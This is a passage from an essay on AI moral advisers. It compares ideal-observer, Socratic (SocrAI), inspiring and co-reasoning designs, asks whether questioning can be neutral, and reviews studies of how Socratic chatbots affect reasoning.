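Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen suggested in 2015 that a user could rank values from a list and an AI system would then recommend what to do. In the version Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu developed in 2018, the user picks an adviser whose moral outlook is close to her own, and the system works out what an ideal observer with that outlook would decide. An ideal observer knows everything relevant and is imaginative, disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. A utilitarian adviser, for example, might tell a user to give up chicken before beef, because it takes many more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat.

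The design combines values clarification with directive teaching, since the user supplies the values and the system gives the verdict. Lara objects that the user can accept or reject the verdict without understanding how it follows from her values. She would then learn nothing, and without the system she would decide as she did before. He also expects her to become less willing to reconsider her values once a seemingly reliable system has based its advice on them. Savulescu and Maslen accept that their design might encourage deference more than deep reflection.

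Giubilini and Savulescu's partial answer is that surprising advice can make someone reconsider. A user who has chosen a utilitarian adviser may find its demands so extreme that she decides she is not a utilitarian after all. That would be real moral learning, but it depends on her noticing that the advice is odd and asking why. If the adviser told her only what she expected, its advice would not prompt her to reconsider.

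#### An adviser that asks questions

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant in 2020, which Lara later called SocrAI. The user begins with her own tentative answer, and the assistant examines it. According to *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, it would ask questions, provide information and point out failures in the user's argument, without committing to any particular ethical view. If she said that farm animals don't mind being eaten, it might ask what she knew about how they live. It would also check whether she was using a word such as "natural" in two senses, whether her reasons were consistent, and whether bias was affecting her judgement.

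Lara's assistant would also warn users when they were too tired or hungry to decide well, and could use virtual reality to show them a situation from someone else's position. It would have no human or animal form and would not imitate emotions, so that users would not become attached to it. Users could interrupt it at any point to ask where its information came from. In January 2023 nobody had brought such an assistant to market, although Jon Rueda told Nautilus that some companies had approached Lara. Anyone can now ask an ordinary chatbot to behave in roughly this way, though without most of these precautions.

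#### Inspiration instead of authority

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, explain why questions might teach better than verdicts. In their example, Sonja and Rahij are deciding whether to go for a walk. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, and then her belief depends on his reliability. Or he can point to the window, and she sees the rain for herself. Landes et al. call the first deference and the second inspiration, and they think a moral adviser should inspire.

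Inspiration works even if the source is unreliable. Suppose Rahij jokes to Sonja, a biologist, that she has made a mess of the statistics in her new paper, and the joke makes her realise that she has made a mistake. In the same way, a user could learn something from an adviser with no moral knowledge, provided that she can judge for herself the considerations it raises. An adviser whose verdicts are inconsistent therefore has good reason to offer arguments and questions instead.

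*Rage against the authority machines* also warns of what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling, the same loss of ability that concerns the Cosmos Institute essay. The paper points out that people who always use satellite navigation get worse at finding their way. It favours the Socratic design among those available partly because the user has to do the reasoning.

### Whether a Socratic adviser can be neutral

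If the woman reaches her own conclusion about meat by answering questions, it may seem that nobody has steered her. Lara claims that SocrAI can be neutral about substantive values, such as whether animals matter as much as people, and committed only to procedural ones, such as consistency, clear concepts and respect for the facts. This might make users clever but not good, but Lara replies that many positions could not survive such scrutiny. Several would, and he thinks the assistant should present as wide a range of them as possible.

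If the woman says that it is wrong to hurt animals for fun but that she enjoys her bacon, a Socratic adviser could ask, "Is enjoying a meal a better reason for hurting a pig than having fun, and if so, why?" If she says instead that meat is wrong because animals suffer, it could ask, "Then would it be all right to eat a hen that had a good life and died without pain?" Both questions test her consistency, and neither states a moral view. But an adviser that always asked questions of the first kind would turn more people against meat than one that always asked questions of the second.

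The inspiring adviser has the same problem. If Rahij hates walking, he can point to the window whenever it rains and keep quiet when the sky clears. Sonja sees each truth for herself, but Rahij chooses which ones she sees. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates leads an enslaved boy to a theorem of geometry by questioning him, which shows how far questions can take someone towards an answer the questioner already has in mind. Lara knows this danger and prefers the Socrates of the *Theaetetus*, who compares himself to a midwife helping others give birth to their own ideas, but that Socrates still has to decide what to ask next.

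Benjamin Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, doubts that Socrates or an AI modelled on him could be completely open about values, since something has to govern their questions and objections. Lara's own procedural standards support that doubt. He says that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that gives equal consideration to the beliefs and interests of all. Much of the disagreement over eating meat is about whether "all" includes pigs, so a designer cannot program this standard without taking a side or leaving the model to take one. The problem is easier to see in virtual reality, where the assistant would have to choose whether to put the woman in the place of the pig, the slaughterman or the grandmother who has cooked the roast.

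Lara also accepts that willing users will mostly be people who share Socrates's belief that an unexamined life is not worth living. Galston's contented farmer does not share that belief, so an adviser that answered his every question with another question would be promoting a view of how to live.

Lara argued that a machine such as SocrAI would probably be more neutral than a human teacher because it lacks our biased emotions, as long as nobody manipulated it. That was reasonable when he could imagine designers writing the rules of good reasoning into the system, but it is much less plausible for models that learn from people's writing and ratings. Researchers such as Kirgis have measured the moral leanings of these models. Rahman and colleagues found that chatbots shifted people's stated values for a while even when told to recommend nothing.

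So Lara's claim is wrong if neutrality means having no influence on the conclusion. But questions still leave the woman more room to reach her own conclusion than a verdict does, because she can answer them in ways the adviser did not expect, and a loaded question is often easier to challenge than a fluent argument. Developers could aim for fairness instead of perfect neutrality. They could check whether the model questions a user who defends eating meat as hard as one who condemns it, and ask people on both sides whether its questions include the ones they would most want the other side to face.

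A developer should not simply require that equal numbers of users move in each direction. If most people who eat meat have never learned how farm animals live, fair questions might turn more of them against eating meat than towards it. The developer would need to find out which questions caused the shift and whether informed meat-eaters consider them fair.

### Co-reasoning

Lang proposes an adviser that learns what a user values and who she would like to become, then reasons with her about the difference. He calls this co-reasoning. The adviser is meant to have more authority than an assistant that just agrees with her, and less than one that decides for her.

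One of his examples is a user who asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. She has told the adviser in the past that she wants to be a vegetarian, but now says that she no longer cares about it. The adviser may have misunderstood her before, she may really have changed her mind, or she may be making an excuse because the food smells good. If it holds her to her old values, it may ignore a real change. If it accepts whatever she says tonight, it may help her to deceive herself. Lang calls this the anchoring problem, and thinks the adviser should deal with it by asking:

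> You told me in March that you wanted to stop eating meat. Have you changed your mind about the animals, or is it just hard to refuse your host?

In this exchange, the adviser should be able to explain why it doubts the user, and she should be able to explain what has changed. The adviser cannot veto her decision, but it can decline to update its picture of her until she has given reasons for the change. *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* similarly suggests that chatbots that make recommendations should ask users not only what they want but also whether they want to want it, because users can answer the first question out of habit.

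This is a good way to keep the adviser from merely echoing the woman, which would have meant telling her to enjoy her dinner. But Lang would have the adviser demand more justification for a sudden, large and poorly explained change than for a small one with a clear motive, which puts the burden on the person who is changing. People persuaded by a single good argument often change suddenly, and may not be able to explain the change well that same evening. If the adviser questions the woman closely whenever she moves away from her old view but never while she keeps it, that view will become harder for her to revise. It would be fairer for the adviser to sometimes ask her why she is still a vegetarian, too.

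Co-reasoning also inherits a limit from Giubilini and Savulescu's design. Lang's adviser never tells the user what is right, only what it thinks she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wants to be. Lang considers the case of an aspiring eugenicist and replies that close self-examination should weaken bad values, or that developers could exclude the most repugnant ones. The first reply is optimistic, because a consistent fanatic may come out of such questioning more confident. Excluding the most repugnant values gives up some neutrality, but that seems right.

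### What trials have measured

*Addressing Autonomy Risks in Generative Chatbots with the Socratic Method* (2025) presents the method as a way to protect users' autonomy. No published trial seems to have compared how Socratic and directive AI answers affect people's moral reasoning, and only such a comparison can establish whether the method protects autonomy better than a clear answer with good reasons.

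The closest studies measured something else. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Education by means of a Socratic Chatbot* (2024), a Socratic tutor encouraged critical thinking better than standard chatbots did, but the student was simulated. *Maike* is a chatbot that questions students about their assumptions and evidence, but its designers left classroom tests to future work.

*Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* reports a study in which people used a chatbot that ended each answer with a hint at something they might want to ask about next. Compared with users of a simple chatbot, they put more effort into forming an opinion and considered more perspectives. A chatbot that added further information from one particular perspective did not have this effect. This suggests that leaving something open can make people think more. But the study was about decisions in general,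 and people can put effort into a moral question and still reason badly.

*Promise, Mimicry, and Surveillance*, a paper on medical education, warns of a "mimicry trap", in which people mistake Socratic-sounding questions for Socratic teaching. A model can ask fluent follow-up questions that teach the learner nothing, and she may still enjoy the conversation. Ratings of how clear, coherent or satisfying the dialogue was would not reveal this failure.

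In 1985, Andre Schlaefli, James Rest and Stephen Thoma reviewed 55 studies of moral education and found that discussing dilemmas produced modest gains on a test of moral reasoning, while programmes shorter than about three weeks had little effect. The test was based on Kohlberg's stages, so anyone who rejects his ranking of them will doubt that higher scores mean better reasoning. If the findings carry over to AI, a single Socratic chat about meat will probably do little to improve the woman's reasoning, even if it changes her opinion.

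To compare these styles, researchers could randomly assign people to an adviser that gives a verdict with reasons, one that only asks questions, or one that states a view and invites criticism. After several weeks, participants would work without AI to explain the best case on each side of a question they had discussed, then judge a new one, such as whether to wear leather. Assessors would mark their reasoning without knowing which adviser they had used. The researchers would also need to count how many people stopped using each adviser. Lara expects many users to find Socratic questioning unpleasant, so an adviser that used it might improve the reasoning of the few who stayed but drive everyone else to a competitor that just tells them the answer.
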